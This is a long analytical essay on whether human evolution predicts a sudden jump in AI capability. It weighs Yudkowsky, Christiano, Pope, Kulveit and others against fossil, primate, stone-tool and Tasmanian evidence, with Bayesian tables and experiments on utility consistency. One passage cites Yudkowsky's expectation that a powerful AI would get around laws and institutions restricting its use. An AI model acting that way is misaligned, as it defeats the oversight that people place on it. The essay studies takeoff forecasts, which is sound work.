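Speed does matter in one way, because a gap persists only if conditions change faster than the outer process can correct the learner. If sweeteners had spread over a hundred thousand years, selection might have had time to alter human tastes. But human genes change over many generations, while developers can retrain a model in weeks or months, so an AI's circumstances would have to change far faster than ours did for a gap to persist. The example of contraception doesn't show whether they will. Bensinger's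 reply treats the two questions separately. It describes the book as taking no side on whether AI progress will be smooth, and the disaster in the book's fictional scenario begins with an AI whose abilities have levelled off near human level.

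## From ape brains to human brains: how sudden the change was

The case for a fast gain in AI capability rests on how little seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky set it out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the two species differ far more in what they can do. Yudkowsky doubts that size explains much of this gap, and infers that most of it comes from how the brain works. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

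Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He sees no sign in the fossils that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If blind mutation and selection could keep improving brains at this pace, an AI that understood its own design and could revise it should improve far faster.

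In a later debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. An AI that was 95% of the way to human-level design might likewise be nearly useless, and the last small improvement might add almost all of its usefulness at once.

### How fast brains grew

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) puts the brains of the earliest hominins, the first members of our branch after it split from the chimpanzees', at around 350 ml. About seven million years later, in the late Stone Age, the *Homo sapiens* average was 1,499 ml, or one doubling every 3.3 million years. Growth was faster towards the end. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), volume rose over the past three million years from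 about 450 ml in *Australopithecus*, similar to a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 ml, a doubling about every 1.8 million years. Neuron counts differ by a similar ratio, with usual estimates of about 86 billion for a human and 28 billion for a chimpanzee.

Brain size is a poor guide to ability across these species. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml. This fits Yudkowsky's view that organisation mattered more than volume.

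Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in bursts. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues collected 285 measurements of skull capacity and 431 of body mass for *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). Nobody knows exactly how the species were related, or how old and heavy each individual was, so they made 1,000 versions of the data, paired them with 1,000 plausible family trees, and ran every model on every pair.

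Püschel and his colleagues found that, after allowing for body size, later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size. The trend within species was also steeper in recent species, such as *Homo sapiens*, than in early ones, and steepest in Neanderthals. They conclude that growth was gradual but accelerating, and reject the idea of short bursts separated by long standstills. An earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), also found that a model with acceleration fitted hominin brains better than one with a constant upward trend.

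The 2023 review, by contrast, finds long periods without growth in brain size, sometimes across the whole Old World, and concludes that the increase was not smooth. Researchers can disagree because the evidence is a few hundred skulls spread over millions of years. But even a burst in the fossil record can last thousands of generations, so under either interpretation, brain growth was not sudden in the way people fear AI progress could be.

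The acceleration could mean that improvements did not become harder to find, which would support Yudkowsky's argument, or that selection for large brains became stronger. If, for example, the pressure tripled while the growth rate only doubled, each unit of pressure produced a third less growth than before. Püschel and colleagues infer from the differing trends that the strength of selection varied between species and periods rather than staying constant. The simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument assumes constant pressure, though he acknowledges in the same paper that the pressure probably increased over time and treats this as a complication to analyse.

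### Apes and toddlers

Fossils cannot show what the larger brains were better at. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) looked for the difference by comparing 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children on the same tests. The children were two and a half and had not yet learned to read or gone to school.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) describes a battery of 16 tasks. Some concern the physical world and involve tracking a moving object, telling quantities apart, and working out how one object affects another. The others concern other minds, and include copying a solution, understanding a communicative cue and following someone's gaze. In one social task, the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. Children followed the example, while apes bit the tube or tried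 to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

The approximate shares of correct responses were:

| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children's brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they did no better than chimpanzees on tasks involving objects. They did better at learning from others and communicating with them. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans evolved specialised social skills for taking part in a culture, and did not simply become more intelligent in general.

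The comparison has limits. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them, and adult humans would do far better on the physical tasks. Having human experimenters may have put the apes at a disadvantage in tasks that depended on reading an experimenter's behaviour. In later studies using similar tests, baboons and macaques performed comparably to apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports the same for ravens, whose brains are much smaller. Either brain size matters less than one might suppose, or the tests miss many of the abilities that a larger brain provides.

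Still, the result makes it plausible that a limited change in how children learn had very large consequences, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. It also raises the possibility that our ancestors improved quickly at something that selection had never favoured in apes.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano based his answer to the chimpanzee argument on that possibility in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the essay at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

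According to this argument, selection in chimpanzees did not mainly favour the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate knowledge. The skills a chimpanzee needs overlap with those abilities only slightly, though without some overlap humans would never have evolved. So we should not be surprised if some simple changes that selection had not produced would make chimpanzees much better at technology.

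What selection favours can also change quickly when a species or its surroundings change. Suppose ape brains slowly improve for other reasons, and every half a million years this makes possible one more small change that would improve the ability to build on others' knowledge by 25%. If selection favours this ability throughout, each change spreads once it becomes possible, and the ability rises gradually. If selection starts to favour it only after ten million years, twenty changes are available at once, and together they multiply the ability by about 87 in the time they take to spread.

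Christiano gives two reasons why selection might fail to improve such a valuable ability for so long. Selection does not favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge barely benefits, even if the group gains enormously. Traits that selection currently favours can therefore improve steadily while other abilities stay the same or improve suddenly.

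Developers, by contrast, want useful AI at every stage. They have a reason to adopt simple changes that would make their systems much more useful early, while the systems are still weak and the gains are modest. An AI on the way to human level would not resemble a chimpanzee, because its makers would have selected it for useful work all along. Christiano concedes that training a single network can suddenly begin to reward a new skill, but he doesn't expect this of the whole field. Progress in usefulness should therefore be much smoother than it was in human evolution.

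Smooth progress in this sense can still be extremely fast. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a sudden jump a chance of about one in three.

Here, what selection optimises affects predictions about speed. The standard may always have been to leave more copies than rivals, but Christiano's argument depends on which traits met that standard at each time. Among peppered moths, soot changed which traits met it within decades. If selection had favoured technological ability all along and our ancestors still leapt ahead late, the leap would be strong evidence that small improvements in a mind can have enormous effects. If selection had only recently begun to favour that ability, the leap may only show how quickly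 selection can work through a backlog of easy improvements.

### Would developers overlook simple changes?

Ngo tests the reply with two questions. The first is whether simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that they learn from one another and build on. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo puts the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, but calls both questions very hard to pin down.

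One reason for doubt about chimpanzees is that culture may be of little use to an animal without good memory and reasoning. If animals copy a technique correctly 90% of the time, it lasts through a chain of about ten learners, and at 95% it lasts through about twenty. A small gain in accuracy could therefore make culture much more valuable, whatever selection had favoured before. Ngo gave a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would be of little use to them. He gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, and 15% to the explanation that those skills were too complex for such animals to evolve.

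Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. Computers become more powerful while researchers overlook an idea, so if the idea works best on powerful computers, the delay makes the eventual jump in capability larger. Developers also may not be able to train for exactly the abilities they want, so they may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. An important ability could then improve suddenly as a by-product, as may have happened in our ancestors.

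One commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and concluded that Christiano had only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo had changed his view only slightly, and explained that the exchange was a rebuttal to a rebuttal of one piece of support for fast AI progress. When a debate is that far removed from the main question, people can easily be arguing about the wrong thing.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the answer to the first question was obvious. Humans evolved from apes, so simple changes of this kind almost certainly existed. He also said the argument doesn't depend on developers being cleverer than evolution. Even if they were equally bad at finding improvements, he would expect steady progress as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness. As an analogy, he described a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because physics involves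 mathematics. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else.

Ngo responded with a thought experiment that isolates the disagreement better than the original questions do. Suppose breeders selected monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards a technological civilisation. Would the monkeys progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did? Shah thought they would, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be similar.

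Shah's distinction between the target and the skill of whoever is aiming seems right to me to the extent that developers can measure usefulness. But a system's usefulness today may be a poor guide to the abilities that will matter most in its successors, and if so, developers are in a position closer to evolution's. Ngo mentions that people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an AI with serious gaps can still be useful, whereas an animal has to be good at everything its survival requires. This helps Christiano's case, because partial improvements should then be useful to developers earlier than they were to apes.

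### Yudkowsky's answer

Commenting on Christiano's essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that evolution was not optimizing for general ability, so progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he objected that this difference doesn't imply that progress will be smooth. In his view, Christiano assumed that technologies normally improve smoothly, found a reason to set aside the one relevant exception, and returned to his assumption.

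The exception is still evidence about which minds are possible. Human brains cope with many fields for which selection never prepared them. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes, so a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must be able to make it capable in all those fields at once, even though evolution did not aim for this.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar argument by picturing designs as a landscape in which height represents intelligence. Evolution moves through it in small steps, so a rapid rise means that the landscape has cliffs, and AI developers could reach them too. A commenter replied that evolution may have moved across the landscape without a consistent direction until very recently, then climbed steadily once selection began to favor intelligence. The climb would look sudden compared with the long history before it even without a cliff,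 so human evolution would be little evidence either way.

Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement can have a huge effect when each step of a process produces the next. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces another. If each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones on average, the number grows about 22,000-fold after 10,000 generations, whereas at 0.999 it shrinks by about the same factor. An AI that improves its own design might cross a similar threshold.

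In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano responded that AI should overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, not when it is already thousands of times faster. Before then, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in history our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He doubted that such a moment can be identified, or that progress in AI can be measured so neatly.

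I think Yudkowsky establishes that a small change to a mind can have broad effects, which Christiano's argument doesn't deny. But Yudkowsky doesn't establish that developers who have been looking for useful changes all along will find such a change late and all at once. We can't learn this from human evolution, because it includes no process that selected for general usefulness from the beginning.

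### Jumps in ability and jumps in effects

Yudkowsky's two numbers cover how similar the brains are and how much each species has changed the world. Brains change the world through ability, which can rise smoothly even when its effects do not. If a project has twenty steps that must all go right, someone who succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the project about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, they complete it 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. An observer who saw only completed projects would think that ability had suddenly appeared. So the lack of chimpanzee spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon, which Yudkowsky asks about, doesn't show that chimpanzees' ability falls as far short of ours as their achievements do.

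Conversely, Yudkowsky expects that AI could become much more capable with little visible effect on the economy, because laws and institutions would restrict its use. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. He expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles, while Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before then. Slow economic growth would be evidence against Christiano's forecast, but it wouldn't show that AI abilities were about to jump.

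Average human brain volume peaked in the late Stone Age and has fallen since. Farming, writing and industry all came after that peak, so brain growth cannot explain the abrupt change of the last ten thousand years.

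## Stone tools and shared knowledge: why human capability sped up

The usual explanation for the rise of farming, writing and industry is cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and techniques and improve them until no individual could have invented them alone. A child with a modern brain and nobody to learn from would be unlikely to invent even a plough.

Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, distinguishes a weak form of cumulative culture from the strong form that humans have. In the weak form, a group improves a behaviour over generations and passes on the improved version. Some animals may do this. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier populations had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations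 their seasonal migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grazing higher up the mountains.

The strong form involves long sequences of steps that depend on one another, which Paige compares to recipes. Flatbread needs only flour, water and heat, but to make a soufflé, someone has to separate the eggs, whip the whites to the right stiffness and fold them into a base without losing the air. Human groups also develop different recipes and combine them, so discoveries make further discoveries easier. A group with ten techniques can try 45 pairs, and a group with twenty can try 190.

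### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used stone tools to estimate when our ancestors came to depend on this kind of knowledge. They counted procedural units, the separate steps in making a tool. Their data paper for this measure, *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, lists 33 possible steps and records which ones each published description of a technology includes. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back* reports that the main analysis used 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites.

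A long sequence is evidence of cumulative culture only if nobody could have come up with it alone. For comparison, the researchers therefore counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no experience of working stone, and by striking flakes at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* report these ranges:

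| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Comparison group, without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That is about 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens* appeared and possibly before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals. Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps to make.

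The date could be too late. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people may have built up knowledge of wooden structures, ropes or nets earlier, but these would have left no trace. In a dissertation, Paige dated the start of this buildup of knowledge to about two million years ago, when toolmakers began to use techniques that random flaking was unlikely to produce. Paige placed the later acceleration within the past million years, but warned that this result was sensitive to dating errors and to the large share of recent sites in the sample.

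Technology as a whole may not have taken off at a single moment, because other measures rose at different times from step counts. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, agree that step counts were nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago. But the length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone had risen sharply before levelling off, and the pieces they made shrank fastest when both step counts and edge length per weight were flattening out.

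It is also unclear how much the earliest toolmakers learned from one another. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) argues that individuals could have worked out these techniques for themselves. If so, the unbroken record is weak evidence that toolmakers learned from one another, because people would have kept reinventing the tools.

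Whatever the exact date, the change was slow by the standards of the AI debate. At twenty years per generation, 600,000 years is 30,000 generations. In that time the longest sequence grew from 7 steps to 18, an average of one extra step every 2,700 generations. Cumulative culture had been under way for more than half a million years before farming began.

### Did Tasmania lose techniques?

If capability depends on shared knowledge, a group with modern brains could become less capable by losing some of that knowledge. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds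 more, including boomerangs, nets, sewn bark canoes and barbed spears.

The best evidence of actual loss comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the record. Some had probably been used to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians also seem to have stopped producing. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, although another archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says only that the Tasmanians had lost or never developed several other items.

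In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, but a few end up better by luck. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that peaks α below the skill of the person they copied and has a spread of β. Skills that are harder to learn have a larger α.

Henrich then applies the Price equation to skills instead of genes, with copying in place of inheritance. Copying the best person instead of an average one raises the group's average by β ln N. Copying badly lowers it by α − 0.577β, where 0.577 comes from the skew of the curve. Together these give

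Δz̄ = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

The table shows the change in average skill each generation for a simple skill (α = 4) and a complex one (α = 7), with β = 1.

| People learning from each other | Simple skill | Complex skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 300 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The larger group improves at both skills. The smaller one improves at the simple skill but gradually loses the complex one, even if its members are just as intelligent, because it is less likely to include a learner lucky enough to make up for everyone else's mistakes. With these numbers, a group needs at least 616 people to sustain the complex skill but only 31 to sustain the simple one.

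In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises their argument that no available data show that population size directly affects how fast a society innovates, and that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the models' predictions. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* adds that such models contradict evidence from hunter-gatherer groups more generally. The model also assumes that everyone can identify the most skilled person and learn from them. If people learn only from those they live with, the population of the whole island matters much less.

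The critics have weakened the claim about population size more than they have weakened the evidence about the tools. However the difference arose, two populations with the same kind of brain, living about 200 kilometres apart, had very different technology. This makes it hard to explain capability by brains alone, which supports the idea that shared knowledge caused the human leap.

### Pope's argument

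Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) uses the same idea to explain the leap without assuming that such leaps are common. Everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits only genes, which selection has changed slightly. Almost all of a species' learning therefore adds nothing to its abilities in the long run.

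Humans got around this bottleneck when parents and teachers began passing on part of what they knew, so that each generation started with better information than the last. Learning within a lifetime had always been much faster than selection, but its results could not build up until then. In Pope's account, human brains improved smoothly before and during this change, but the improvement had little effect until culture could preserve what people learned, after which the effect was enormous.

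Pope explains the breadth of human ability in the same way. He thinks people became capable in many fields because they spent generations gathering knowledge about each of them, including through science. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think a fairly simple change in how minds worked made people capable in many fields at once.

Pope illustrates how much culture could speed things up by comparing the 1.26 billion updates a brain makes in a generation (two a second for twenty years) with the single update selection makes. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of knowledge, culture still makes about 126,000 updates per generation, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution.

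The calculation treats one update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection on an entire species. But selection can change the frequencies of many genes at once. If it shifts a thousand in each generation, and we count each shift as an update, culture's lead falls a thousandfold. The share of learning that people pass on is also a guess, and the result is just as sensitive to it.

| Share of learning passed on | Culture's lead, if selection makes 1 update per generation | If it makes 1,000 |
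|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,260 | 1.3 |

One could also argue for a higher figure, because thousands of people learn at the same time and do not all learn the same things. The main difficulty is that a brain update and a change in gene frequency have no common unit, so the ratio of their counts doesn't measure how much useful information each process gains.

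The tools suggest that 126,000 is too high, at least for most of prehistory. At that rate, each line of descent would have added nearly four billion lasting updates to human knowledge over the past 600,000 years. Even if most of those updates concerned plants, animals and other people, eleven more steps in stoneworking seems like very few.

Perreault (2026) gives a much lower figure in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*. Humans spread about 300 times as fast as a typical group of related mammal species would. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, Perreault used range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species to work out how the area a group covers depends on its age, its number of species and the variety of their body sizes. Humans took just under 300,000 years to reach their current range, while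 a typical group would need about 88 million years to cover as much area and would split into some 2,200 species along the way.

This tests Pope's number only indirectly, since spreading across the planet is just one result of knowledge and stops when the land runs out. Mesoudi also cautions that cooperation, language or individual intelligence could explain some of the speed. But Pope's argument doesn't depend on a factor of 100,000, because a process 300 times as fast as genetic change would also look like a sudden leap in the history of life.

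### Animals pass on learning too

Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) disputes the first step of Pope's account, that death wipes out what animals learn. Many animals teach their young or let them imitate. They also influence the next generation through hormones, conditions in the womb and changes to the landscape, such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in certain brain areas respond both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another do it, which Kulveit takes to be machinery for copying. Passing on learning is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times. It would be surprising if an enormous benefit from doing more of it had gone unused until humans appeared.

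Kulveit suggests that our ancestors already passed on as much knowledge as was worth the effort, until something else changed and made it worthwhile to pass on more. That change could have been the arrival of language, or of ideas that could spread from brain to brain and improve as they went. Human children absorb knowledge much better than young chimpanzees, but this doesn't settle the matter, because thousands of generations of living with culture would have selected for that ability whatever had started the process. Kulveit draws a comparison with dogs. Chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but a hidden store of tameness isn't why their ancestors became pets.

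Field evidence supports Kulveit on the basic fact. The 2025 review that describes the bighorn sheep also reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. The University of Oxford's *Study shows that chimpanzees perform the same complex behaviours* (2024) reports that wild chimpanzees organise their tool use into sequences that share many properties with human ones. The abilities behind language and technology may therefore have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, millions of years before the leap in human capability they are supposed to explain.

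Experiments suggest that bumblebees and chimpanzees can learn skills from trained companions that they fail to invent themselves. This counts against the idea that only humans can pass on behaviour too difficult for a learner to work out alone. But people invented the skills and trained the first animals, and learning a skill is not the same as improving it and passing on the better version. Wild bumblebees would have little chance to pass on improvements, because their colonies usually die at the end of the season and only young queens survive the winter.

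A commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed a repair to Pope's account along these lines. Animals pass on a little knowledge, but for knowledge to accumulate, a species must pass on more new knowledge than it loses through death. If a group loses 5% of its knowledge each generation and discovers 3%, after a hundred generations it has about 13% of the original amount. It would have about seven times the original amount if it discovered 7% instead. A small improvement in memory, teaching or group size could therefore take a species over the threshold, and earlier animals just below it would have benefited little.

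The commenter thinks that only symbolic language can carry enough general knowledge to cross it. Kulveit answers that this supports the other side, because language is the kind of invention that might arrive suddenly. Its arrival could depend more on happening to find the right system of symbols than on how much information a brain can absorb. Kulveit gives the example of a fantasy world where anyone who repeats a particular 128-bit string can cast a powerful spell. Apes there could have excellent memories and still gain nothing until one of them found the string.

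The threshold saves Pope's claim that lost learning held animals back, but it doesn't explain why our ancestors crossed it when they did, or why farming came so long afterwards. Another of Kulveit's readers noted that people began farming independently in six places. A new mutation is unlikely to explain that. A worldwide change fits better, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, together with knowledge that had been building up everywhere.

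### When the human leap counts as evidence

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives us no reason to expect a leap in AI. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode. Pope thinks AI could still improve very fast in other ways, such as by contributing to AI research, but he considers that a separate question to settle with evidence from AI.

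The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning about evidence. He argued that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely be less inclined to expect a sudden leap from AI, so the history that actually happened must make them more inclined to expect one. He thought the carmaker's landmines would be a useful warning about how companies behave if it had also made the best cars in the world.

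Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what they disagree about. Let L be the claim that there is a general law: whenever a slow process creates a faster learner, the learner's abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Let E be the human leap. Then

P(L | E) = P(E | L)P(L) / [P(E | L)P(L) + P(E | not L)P(not L)]

Suppose someone who knew nothing of human history gave the general law a 20% chance of being true, and thought a human leap 95% likely if it were. Once they learn that the leap happened, how confident they should be in the law depends on how likely the leap would have been if the law were false.

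| Chance of a human leap without a general law | Probability of the law, given the leap | Probability of the law, had history been gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

The top row is close to the position Pope attributes to Soares, that the leap would be almost inexplicable without a general law. The bottom row is Pope's own position, that the bottleneck made a leap nearly certain even without the law, so seeing one should not change anyone's mind. Mowshowitz's argument is correct in the first two rows, where a gradual history would have been strong evidence against the law. It fails in the last row, because a gradual history would have been equally surprising with or without the law. Pope accepted this, replying that Mowshowitz's gradual world was close to impossible and that seeing it would have overturned nearly everything Pope believed about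 how learning systems improve.

Pope's position therefore requires near certainty about what caused the leap, and Kulveit denies that we have it. Suppose we are 70% confident in the bottleneck account. If the account is right, a leap was 95% likely even without a general law, and if it is wrong, only 20% likely. The overall chance of a leap without the law is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 72.5%, and the probability of the law rises from 20% to about 25%. If we are only 30% confident in the bottleneck account, the probability of the law rises to about 36%. On numbers like these, Mowshowitz is right that human history is evidence, though Pope is right that it is much weaker than it first appears.

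"The human leap" is also a very coarse description of what happened. If a small change in the mind was enough to bring a sudden and general gain in ability, we might expect that gain soon after the change. Yet *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before farming. Suppose a delay this long had a 20% chance if the law is true and a 50% chance if knowledge simply had to build up. The delay would then lower the 32% in the middle row to 16%, below where it started. Yudkowsky, who dates the human takeoff to the last 50,000 years, could reply that the decisive change in the mind came late. The delay would then be much shorter and count for less, but he would need evidence for that change other than the takeoff it is supposed to explain.

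## The Moon landing: capability without one fixed goal

Knowledge can build up among people who have different goals, or whose goals change from year to year. The Apollo programme, which landed the first people on the Moon, is a good case for asking whether capability needs steadier goals than these. Yudkowsky and Soares both use the landing to show how far human abilities reached beyond anything natural selection had favoured.

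On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969. According to The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo*, the programme employed 400,000 Americans at its peak. Andrews (2016), in *10 Things You May Not Know About the Apollo Program*, counts about 34,000 NASA employees and 375,000 outside contractors. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, puts the total cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973.

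Eight years is less than half a human generation, so natural selection had no time to produce better rocket engineers. NASA hired engineers instead, and its own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026).

These people did not all want the same thing. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes communities within NASA that differed over priorities and competed for resources. Smithsonian Magazine's *Apollo's Army* mentions broken marriages, absent fathers and lost sleep, so the work conflicted with other things the workers cared about. Individual motives are harder to document, but a workforce that size presumably included people who mainly wanted a wage, a promotion or an interesting problem.

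### How closely people fit a utility function

Each of those workers might still have had a fixed utility function. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people have one by looking for choices that no such function could produce.

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known test, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students pairs of gambles in which one had a slightly smaller prize but a slightly better chance of winning. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were easy to ignore. Eight students chose between every pair twenty times over five weeks. The last column shows one student's choices.

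| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | How often the student chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | 75% (over b) |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | 85% (over c) |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | 80% (over d) |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | 85% (over e) |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | 85% (over a) |

A utility function u for these choices would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(d) > u(e) > u(a), which is impossible, just as no score could rise all the way around the bacteria's cycle. Another student described the rule behind such choices, which was to take the bigger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Asked whether this might lead to circular choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

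Six of the eight students made circular choices, five of them to a statistically significant degree. But Tversky had picked these eight from eighteen because a preliminary session suggested they might. He was testing whether circular preferences can occur, not how common they are. Of 36 other students, 13 met the criterion from the preliminary session with these gambles, but only 6 did when the steps between the chances of winning were twice as large.

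Average choices can also be circular even if a person ranks the options consistently on each occasion. Suppose the student in the table always had a clear ranking, but that the ranking sometimes changed. In the four choices between neighbouring gambles from a to e, the student chose the later gamble 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time, which adds up to 75%. The student must then have ranked all five gambles in order from a to e on at least 25% of occasions, and so should have chosen a over e at least that often. The student actually did so 15% of the time, or three times in twenty, and the gap is small enough to be chance. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences was lacking.

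Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later found that circular preferences can be the most common pattern for specially designed lotteries. Three lotteries illustrate the mathematical curiosity behind their design. Each has three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 and 9 for the first, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first pays more than the second five times in nine, the second beats the third equally often, and so does the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has circular preferences, although all three pay 5 on average.

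These experiments were designed to find inconsistent choices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) gives a better idea of how consistent people are in ordinary choices. The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next.

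Suppose someone can put up to 100 points in account X or 50 in account Y, or any mixture at that rate, and chooses 20 in X and 40 in Y. Next time the limits are reversed, and they choose 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, they could have had the other bundle for only 80% of their budget, so each choice implies that they prefer the bundle they chose, and the two choices contradict each other. Choi and colleagues score consistency by how far the budgets must shrink to remove all such contradictions. This person would score 0.80, and a perfect utility maximiser would score 1.

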